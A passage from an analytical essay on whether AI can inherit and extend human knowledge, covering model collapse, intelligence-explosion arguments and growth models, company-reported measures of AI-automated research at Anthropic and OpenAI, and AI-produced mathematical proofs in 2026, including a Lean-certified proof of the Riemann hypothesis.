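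Some knowledge is missing from the record simply because nobody bothered to write it down or wanted to publish it. Scientists tend to leave failed experiments out of their papers, and a company may keep its best manufacturing process secret. A model trained on published papers therefore learns about fewer failures than a doctoral student does in the laboratory, and it may suggest an approach that several groups have already tried and abandoned without publishing the result.

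An AI system also does not inherit the means to do experiments. If it proposes a new alloy, somebody has to make the alloy and test it. People can give a system control of an automated laboratory, so this is a limit on its access and may not be a limit on its abilities. The limit matters far more in biology than in mathematics, where most of the work can take place on paper or in a computer.

Tacit knowledge is less of a barrier to AI than Polanyi's examples might suggest. They show that it is hard to program a skill as a list of rules, but a neural network learns from examples and doesn't need anyone to state the rules. Programs learned to recognise faces this way, although people can't explain very well how they recognise a face. So the problem is mainly a lack of examples. A system might learn glassblowing too if someone filmed a thousand hours of skilled work and recorded the temperature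 of the glass, or let a robot practise for long enough.

Some human knowledge still exists only in people. It survives because they keep teaching it in laboratories and workshops. If they stopped, an AI system trained on every published paper couldn't restore it.

### Whether AI can go beyond its inheritance

An AI system that inherited all human knowledge might still only repeat it. The political scientist Henry Farrell and his co-authors Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans take something close to this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They think large models have more in common with markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than with intelligent agents, because the models summarise and reorganise what people have produced, and lose some of it in the process. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises their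 position.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) makes a related claim about justification. It holds that language models reliably pass on information that other people have established, but don't have their own reasons for believing it. They may be good sources in the way that an encyclopedia is, but somebody else has to find things out.

This is a plausible description of a model that has only learned to predict text, because it learns what people tend to write, whether or not that is the best they can do. In Henrich's model, a population that copies at random, without favouring the more skilled, accumulates nothing. Vaesen's simulations produced much the same result.

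AI could add to knowledge even if, like a market, it only reorganised what people already know. A market price combines information from thousands of buyers and sellers, none of whom could have worked it out alone. Similarly, if a model found that a known result in one field solved an open problem in another, people would learn something new, even though people had supplied both the result and the problem.

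In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI can escape the limits of imitation. They say that human data can't contain discoveries that people have not made yet. They suggest that an AI system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits, as people then did. To do better, it would have had to make predictions and see whether they came true.

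Some researchers want AI systems to learn mainly by acting and observing the results, and to be scored on those results. If human experts instead score each attempt before its results are known, a system can't learn a strategy that is better than the experts realise. Under this approach, a system that designs materials would learn from the measured strength of each one.

Their precedent is AlphaZero, a program that Silver and others developed for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The developers gave it the rules but no human games to study. It began by playing at random against itself and adjusted its play according to who won. It then beat the strongest existing programs in all three games.

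An earlier program, AlphaGo, was trained first on human games and then by playing against itself. In a 2016 match, its 37th move in one game astonished expert players. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, and that the move came from its training against itself. So AI systems can sometimes get past what people have taught them.

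This doesn't mean that AI systems can do the same in every field. A board game has complete rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games at almost no cost. Mathematical proofs share some of these features because a formal verifier can check each attempt, and AI systems have now produced new theorems. Silver and Sutton mention AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more. It needed both the human proofs and its own experience.

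Medicine is much harder because a drug trial may take years, which leaves a system only a few to learn from. Silver and Sutton suggest that there are plenty of other signals in the world, such as a person's heart rate or a student's exam results, but these can mislead. A drug might improve patients' heart rate without helping them live longer. In history or philosophy, it is often unclear what would count as a score.

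The two sides are also partly discussing different systems. Farrell and his co-authors mainly describe models that learn from human culture, and Silver and Sutton agree that this kind of learning isn't enough. Developers now often combine it with reinforcement learning, so one system can learn both from what people have written and from its own attempts. How far it can go beyond what people have written depends on how well those attempts can be scored. The second half of premise 1 is therefore well supported for games and parts of mathematics, but more doubtful where results are slow or hard to judge.

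### Training on AI-generated text

AI systems now write a lot of text, and another worry is that developers may train later systems on it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models get steadily worse if each learns from text written by the one before, a decline they called model collapse.

When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose a word makes up 1 in 1,000 of the words people use, and a very simple model learns how often to use each word from a sample of 1,000 words. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample won't contain the rare word. If it doesn't, the model will never use the word, and a second model that learns only from the first can't recover it. Over many generations of models, more rare words disappear and the text becomes more uniform.

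Real language models are much more complicated, but Shumailov and colleagues saw a similar decline in one with 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. By the ninth generation, a passage that should have been about medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10 per cent of the original human text in each round, the decline was slight.

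As with Henrich's net-makers, each generation in this experiment copies the last imperfectly, but nobody picks out the better attempts. The harshest version of the experiment also used no human text after the first round, which is unlike what most developers would do.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested a more realistic version, in which they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. The models' errors then stayed within a limit, however many generations they trained. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that a fixed share of AI-generated data as small as 1 per cent could stop a model from improving as its training set grew. The two findings are compatible, since errors can stay within a limit without getting smaller. Keeping old human text may therefore prevent collapse without being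 enough for models to keep improving.

Checking AI-generated material before training on it may help more. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues had models generate many answers, then used a verifier to choose which ones to train on. This prevented the decline in tests on a matrix algebra problem and on news summaries, even when the verifier made some mistakes. The selection restored the step in the ratchet where learners favour the better attempts.

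Text isn't bad training material just because an AI wrote it. An AI's proof that has passed a formal verifier is as correct as one by a human mathematician, and a later system can safely learn from it. But no program can check whether an AI-written essay on the causes of the First World War offers a sound interpretation, and a second AI system trained on the same books would be a weak check. For work like this, developers still need historians to find new documents and judge which interpretations the evidence supports.

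## Whether AI research could outpace human research

Premise 2 is that AI systems will extend knowledge faster than people do, partly because they will improve themselves. People have argued about AI self-improvement for sixty years, mostly without data. Some data now exists, but nearly all of it comes from the companies that build the systems.

### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

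"Unquestionably" is too strong, because each machine could improve on the last without any of them becoming much better than the first. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. No machine would ever be even 22 per cent better than the first. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the key issue is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

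Yudkowsky had already argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in 2008. They disagreed about where abilities come from. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could make an enormous difference, because a human brain differs little in design from a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have been to the Moon. One project with the right insight might therefore quickly pull far ahead of everyone else.

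Hanson thought that abilities come mostly from the many separate pieces of knowledge and skill that people accumulate and share. He discussed Douglas Engelbart, who developed computer tools in the 1960s partly so that his team could use them to build better tools. The team invented the mouse but didn't outgrow the rest of the computer industry.

Language models give each side some support. The basic training method can be described in a few pages and works for both law and chemistry, which is the kind of general insight Yudkowsky had in mind. But a model contains no knowledge until it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and several rival companies have stayed fairly close to each other in capability, as Hanson would have expected.

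In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed an AI system's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At first people supply all the effort. Later the system supplies some of it, so effort grows as the system gets better. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how the difficulty changes, since progress slows if, for example, effort doubles while difficulty triples.

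### Whether one mind could do it

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet objected that the idea of an intelligence explosion wrongly treats intelligence as a property of individual minds. A person's brain accounts for only part of what they can do, and the rest comes from language, books, tools and other people. Someone with Einstein's brain who grew up alone in a forest would not discover relativity. In Chollet's view, civilisation as a whole produces better machines, and no single mind, however clever, could take over that job.

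The usual reply is that AI systems inherit civilisation's output, or at least the part that people wrote down. They also don't have to work alone. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. That many agents are not much like a lone genius in a forest, but they are a poor substitute for a civilisation because copies of the same model probably share many blind spots.

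Chollet made another point that this reply doesn't address. Science already improves itself, since scientists use its results to do better research. The effort people put into it has grown exponentially, but he thought the pace of discovery had stayed roughly constant because each discovery took more effort than the last.

### A model of research

Economists have a standard model for this. It comes from Charles Jones (1995), a different economist from the Benjamin Jones who studied inventors' patents. In the model, the number of new ideas per year is proportional to

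S^λ × A^φ

where S is research effort and A is the stock of existing ideas. The exponent λ describes what extra effort buys. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many new ideas. If it is less than 1, they have fewer than that, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes the effect of existing ideas. If φ is positive, old ideas make new ones easier to find. If φ is negative, earlier researchers have used up the easy discoveries and new ones are harder to find.

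Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as a field's rate of progress divided by its number of researchers. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity had halved about every 13 years. Growth continued because people kept putting more effort into research.

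In the model, falling research productivity means that φ is less than 1, so a fixed number of researchers would expand the stock of ideas by a smaller percentage each year.

With AI, research effort (S) doesn't have to stay fixed. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling the stock of ideas (A) lets the same computers do twice as much research. S then grows in proportion to A, so the number of new ideas per year is proportional to A^(λ + φ). Dividing by A gives the stock's percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1). This rate rises as the stock grows only if λ + φ is greater than 1.

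If the first doubling of the stock takes ten years, the later ones take:

| λ + φ | First four doublings, in years | Long-run result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10, 14.1, 20, 28.3 | Growth gets slower in percentage terms |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 10, 7.1, 5, 3.5 | Growth accelerates without limit |

In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 34 years. This is impossible in reality, so the model must fail at some point, but a lot of progress might happen first.

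Bloom's findings therefore don't rule out an explosion. If λ is 0.8 and φ is 0.5, ideas get harder to find in his sense, and research slows down unless more people join it. But λ + φ is 1.3, so research by AI systems that kept improving themselves would accelerate.

### What could stop it

The model assumes that better ideas turn into more research effort. This may not happen, because research needs other things besides thought.

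Suppose developing a drug takes four years of design and laboratory work, then six years of trials. If AI cut the first four years to nothing, development would still take six years instead of ten, which is less than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. According to The Decoder, human review of code has become a similar bottleneck at Anthropic.

Research on AI depends on experiments, which take computing power. To find out whether a new training method works, a company usually has to train a model with it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while final training runs used 10 per cent. If AI systems proposed ten times as many experiments, most of them might have to wait. It is unclear how far clever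 planning can make up for a shortage of chips, and the one attempt to estimate this that Cunningham and colleagues discuss was inconclusive.

Better methods may also need more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that past improvements in AI algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. If that continues, an AI system could invent an excellent training method that brings little benefit until its developers have more computing power.

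AI may instead speed up only some of the work. If training a model involves two steps of 10 hours each, and AI can improve only the second, making that step ten times faster cuts the total from 20 hours to 11. Making it infinitely fast would only cut the total to 10. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

It is hard to predict which steps AI will be unable to improve. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that AI may take some time to learn to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. The article also notes that designing algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began doing it.

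Companies can relax some of these limits by spending more. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops of this kind to be slower than the research loop. These economic loops may also meet political resistance. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

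### How strong the loop is

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping a programmer to AI building its own successor. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. AI could do all of a company's research without causing such an acceleration if the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough, a possibility Good overlooked in his argument.

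They roughly estimate what a self-sustaining acceleration would take, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from models' results on many tests. The estimate has three steps.

1. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year. A 15 per cent increase in research effort therefore seems to make algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient.
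2. A 15 per cent increase in efficiency raises a model's score by about one point.
3. If that extra point increases research effort by at least another 15 per cent, it leads to a further point, and the loop can sustain itself.

They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent per point, below the 15 per cent needed.

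Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Two of them wrote in a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that their estimate was "very loose" and meant as a first draft.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. Suppose each point of progress from outside inputs produces another half point through the loop, which produces another quarter, and so on. The total approaches two points, so the loop eventually doubles the speed of progress. By the same reasoning, a loop with 9/15 of the strength needed to sustain itself would eventually make progress about two and a half times as fast.

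The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he means strength in the same sense, the loop would be speeding up AI progress by only about 11 to 25 per cent.

### What the companies report

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies measuring themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The scale runs from level 0, where AI is not involved, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found that Claude operated at level 4 on 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude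 had not reached level 5 in any area.

Anthropic produced these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that companies have no standard method for such measurements and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't show how much faster research is going. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74 per cent of the original time, so it would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people have to supervise its work.

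OpenAI's spending figures also show that its researchers were using AI agents much more, but not what they gained from them. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

Anthropic also said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at the company and put the current pace at about double. METR's researchers had examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

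According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range for the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times.

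The September and November findings differ partly because they covered different models. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

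Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He says revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

METR also gave reasons its figure might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in that conclusion.

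Staff estimates are weaker evidence. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because respondents had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

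Over the 16 points in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the estimate of a fourfold gain falls well short of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, while the estimate of a twelvefold gain would just reach it. But the twelvefold figure is for a newer model, which probably scores higher, so the gain per point would be smaller than this suggests.

METR's finding fits Cunningham and colleagues' estimate better than it fits Naam's. A doubling of the pace is roughly what a loop with half the required strength would eventually produce. But the finding covers only one company's pace over about a year, and the loop's full effect might take longer to appear.

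### Whether AI can do the harder parts of research

Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would probably be much stronger if AI could carry out whole research projects well.

AI systems have rapidly improved at reproducing published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a system gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test 15 months later. However, the test doesn't require them to choose a research question or find a method that works, because the paper's researchers have already done both.

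METR's report deals with original work. According to McCandlish's reply to the report, quoted by ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The Indian Express reports that METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may quickly pick all the apples within its reach. Output rises sharply, then falls back when only the high apples are left, unless someone builds a taller robot. An early burst of discoveries by AI would therefore be poor evidence of how fast AI could keep making them.

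The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees that AI would make the easiest discoveries first, but thinks there are many of them. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that he expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where systems went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous problems in about three years. He argues that in both subjects a system can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He also estimates that an automated researcher, working faster than a person and without a break, could do about 50 times as much work in a week.

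The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. Checking a proof takes much less computing power than training a large AI model, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November shows how far systems can get in mathematics, but Understanding AI points out that nobody knows whether the same ability will speed up AI research.

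The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam similarly argues that, because of diminishing returns, accelerating AI progress will require exponentially more money and computing power. METR's report weakens his argument that there is no sign of acceleration but doesn't address this one.

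In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective computing power for AI would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's estimate is for a different event, so it doesn't contradict the earlier ones. An AI system could become able to build its own successor without a self-sustaining acceleration.

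### Outpacing people without an explosion

AI could outpace human research even without an intelligence explosion. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* quotes a 2025 argument by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who noted that AI's research capacity had been growing hundreds of times faster than people's, so total research effort would still grow much faster than before if AI progress slowed 100-fold. More effort doesn't always lead to more discoveries, especially where experiments are slow, but this growth wouldn't need to last long to make a large difference.

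Suppose people start with 100 units of knowledge and add 1 unit a year. AI adds 0.1 units in the first year, and its output doubles every year.

| Year | AI's output that year | AI's total | Human stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 101 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 104 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 105 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 25.5 | 108 |
| 10 | 51.2 | 102.3 | 110 |
| 11 | 102.4 | 204.7 | 111 |

AI starts producing more knowledge per year than humans in year 5, when it has contributed only about 3 per cent of all knowledge. In year 11, AI's total passes everything humans have ever discovered. Someone who judged by AI's total about six years earlier, in year 5, would have seen little reason for concern.

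The result changes if AI's yearly output stops growing. If it levels off at 12.8 units in year 8, AI's total passes the human stock in year 15, only four years later than if growth had continued. If it levels off at 1.6 units in year 5, AI's total doesn't pass the human stock until year 175. If it levels off at 0.8 units in year 4, AI never catches up. Evidence from the first few years could not distinguish between these cases.

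Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, gives reasons to expect some levelling off in the rate at which knowledge is produced. In his model, knowledge helps to create more knowledge, which on its own would make growth explosive, but shortages of energy and other resources eventually limit how much is produced each year. Obsolete ideas and false information slow production further. He also expects that people might need many years to check hypotheses that AI produces quickly. The model is one independent researcher's work, and he says that the data needed to fit its fuller version don't exist yet, so we can't use it to work out where the limit is.

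In these examples, the germ theory of disease and a minor result about an obscure enzyme count equally, so AI could produce most of the units while people still made most of the important discoveries. Human output is also fixed in the examples, although people may discover more with AI's help. When a biologist and an AI system make a discovery together, it isn't obvious who should get the unit.

A single total also leaves out differences between fields. Cunningham and colleagues think an early acceleration is more likely in tasks that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, with slower progress in messier subjects. AI could then be far ahead in mathematics while historians still did most of the new work in history.

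## Mathematics in 2026: checked proofs that no one yet understands

Mathematics is the first field where AI systems have produced major results faster than people can read them, so it is the best available test of premise 3, that people will not be able to absorb what AI produces.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had already accepted one famous proof that nobody could check by hand, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1977 proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. If some maps needed a fifth colour, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to show that it couldn't contain any.

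The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had read a complete proof of the four-color theorem. People who accepted it were relying partly on an experiment, the result of running a computer program. He imagined a society that trusted its best mathematician, Simon, so much that "Simon says" became a valid step in a proof. Simon resembles the oracle that Heidari and Mohseni imagined. Tymoczko agreed that there was good evidence that computers were reliable, but it was the kind of evidence physicists use, which mathematics had supposedly never needed.

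According to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, confidence in the four color theorem grew slowly until a simpler proof made acceptance almost universal. That proof, from 1997, still needed a computer but had only 633 arrangements to check. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a formal verifier checked the whole argument, including the programs, so a bug in Appel and Haken's software could no longer undermine the theorem.

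Proofs that people check by hand can also contain errors. Newspapers celebrated Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem when he presented it in 1993, but a reviewer then found a serious flaw that took Wiles a year to fix. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands only their own part.

The AI proofs of 2026 are harder to understand than Appel and Haken's proof, because Appel and Haken at least understood their own strategy, whereas AI found much of the strategy in the new proofs.

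### From May to September

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Suppose someone marks n points on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one centimetre apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. For large enough n, it would stay below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. A disproof means that, for some fixed power above 1, arbitrarily large sets of points have more such pairs than n raised to that power. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who called this "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry.

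In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. The conjecture says that if a map that moves points by polynomial formulas stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample is usually much easier to check than a long proof. Someone can compute the stretching factor with algebra software, then look for two points that the map sends to the same place, which no second map could separate.

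The mathematician Christina Pagel reviews the year's results in her blog post *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026). She treats both disproofs as settled but describes OpenAI's later results only as claims.

At the start of August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten major open problems. The solutions came with Lean proofs, so outsiders could check the logic without trusting OpenAI. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things they would still need to check: whether the file assumes extra axioms, whether it contains the command "sorry", which lets a writer skip a step, and whether the formal statement matches the conjecture in the title. For example, if the file's definition of "prime" included every odd number, it would be trivial to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes,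 and Lean would accept the proof.

A much bigger claim followed on 8 September, when OpenAI said its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down into physically impossible infinities. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and by the start of 2026 people had solved only one of them. Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that Alain Connes, one of the mathematicians involved, called the seven problems "totally inaccessible to computers". It also reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours.

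This result is less secure than the others. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, relaying a BBC report, says researchers have less confidence in it than in the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI also faced complaints that it had relied on others' earlier work more than it acknowledged. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a rival solution, also produced with AI's help, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. Pagel notes that this would be a stronger result than OpenAI's.

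### The October manuscripts

The manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October cover nearly 400 families of problems, according to Hadari and Koberda. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026), a commentary by the mathematician David Manderscheid, puts the number of papers at 722, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. According to Pagel, just under half came with Lean proofs.

Someone therefore has to read the other half to find out whether they are right. Manderscheid writes that OpenAI has already retracted some of the papers because of mistakes, but he doesn't say how many or which. He also thinks a human mathematician couldn't understand most of the 722, including many that have passed Lean's check.

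If an expert needed a month to understand each paper, 722 papers would take about 60 years of work. Sixty experts could clear the backlog from one such release in a year, but people couldn't keep up if a company published that many papers every month. The month is only a guess, and the most important papers may take much longer.

On 24 November, OpenAI claimed to have found the exact value of the matrix multiplication exponent, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, Pagel found that people solved about three famous problems a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI. For 2026 she counted 13 claimed solutions, all with AI, although three were not yet on the list.

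### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann extended the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … to complex values of s, which gives the zeta function. In 1859 he conjectured that, apart from some well-understood cases, this function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2.

These zeros limit the error in a standard formula for the number of primes up to x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error grows roughly like x^θ at most. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The hypothesis would guarantee a limit on the error even where x is too large for anyone to count the primes. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if it is true, the error for x above 2,657 is less than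 (√x × ln x) ÷ (8π), which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion.

Few mathematicians doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and they had spent a century proving results that assume it. Computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros, but no one had proved it for all of them.

In August, Anthropic said that an unreleased version of Claude had increased the share of zeros known to fit the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American explained that even a share of 100 per cent would not prove the hypothesis, because exceptions could remain. For example, the share of whole numbers that are not perfect squares approaches 100 per cent as the range grows, yet there are infinitely many perfect squares. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that none of the approaches offered a path to proving the hypothesis.

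OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that θ is less than 1 by some fixed amount, while the full hypothesis says that θ is exactly 1/2. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, and he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the code. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge apologised for saying a written version would take 250,000 pages, a joke that news outlets have repeated as a real figure.

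### Who did the work

Alpöge's note is the main evidence about how he and Claude divided the work, and the blogger thezvi quotes it at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches that had worked in a simpler setting, and found the right place to try them on the full problem. He says Claude amazed him more and more from then on, and "far outpaced" him near the end.

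The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His method depends on multiplicity, the number of times a root counts. For example, 3 counts twice as a root of (x − 3)². A polynomial of degree 10 has at most ten roots, but if each root counts five times, it has at most two. Stepanov could therefore put an upper limit on the number of points that satisfied an equation by constructing a polynomial that had each of them as a root many times.

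Mathematicians test a polynomial for a repeated root by differentiating it, but they have no direct way to differentiate a whole number such as 7. Claude suggested using a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift serves part of the purpose that multiplicity serves for polynomials. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have about √X lifts. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

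The project took about six weeks. The first entry in the note's timeline is the "Stepanov determinant", dated 6 October, which thezvi identifies as an OpenAI announcement. If that is right, a result from one company's AI system helped people and AI at another company reach a much larger result within weeks, as premise 1 predicts.

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the partnership to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The proof therefore doesn't show that Claude could have solved the problem alone. However, IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, especially higher-rank automorphic forms, the family of symmetric functions that includes the theta lifts.

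Alpöge works for Anthropic, and he made the announcement the day after the company's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and denied that it was deliberate. His employer's interest is a reason for caution about how he describes Claude's role, but it does not affect the proof, because anyone with a large enough computer can check the code.

### How mathematicians certified the proof

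The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November. Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean. The Lean Focused Research Organisation (FRO), which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certification. The Lean community blog lists four criteria, taken from a blog post published eight days before Alpöge released his code.

1. **The formal statement is right.** Alpöge and Claude did not write it. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier.
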